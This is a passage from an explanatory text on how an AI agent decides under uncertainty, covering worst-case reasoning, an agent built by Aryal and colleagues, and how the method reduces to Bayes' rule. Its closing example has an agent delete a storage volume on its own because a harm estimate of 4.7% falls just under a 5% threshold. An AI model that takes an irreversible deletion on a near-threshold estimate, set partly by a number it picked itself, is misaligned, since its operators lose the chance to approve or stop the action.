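The offset is the right-hand term in each sum. If all the balls are black, a match means tails and the ticket is worthless, but a mismatch would have meant heads. The offset accounts for the dollar the ticket would have paid half of the time. Keeping the ticket has the better worst case, so the agent no longer sells at a loss.

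Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working agent of this kind. It handles only simple repeated choices with a finite number of outcomes. In a test where the agent had no basis for assigning probabilities to the possible environments, its worst-case shortfall from the best strategy was smaller than that of classical learning agents. When each hypothesis is complete and the agent has a probability for each one, the method reduces to Bayes' rule.

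It also lets an agent average over some hypotheses and take the worst case over others, which suits the catch-all better than the cautious guardrail does. Suppose the agent gives 96% to the three listed uses of the storage volume, in their original proportions, and 4% to "something else", about which it assumes the worst. The harm estimate is

$$0.96 \times 0.68\% + 0.04 \times 100\% \approx 4.7\%.$$

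This is just under the 5% threshold, so the agent deletes the volume. For a routine volume, the 4% could come from counting the uses that had appeared only once. For the first migration of a one-off system, the agent would have to choose the number itself. If it chose 5% instead of 4%, the estimate would be 5.6%, and it would ask before deleting.
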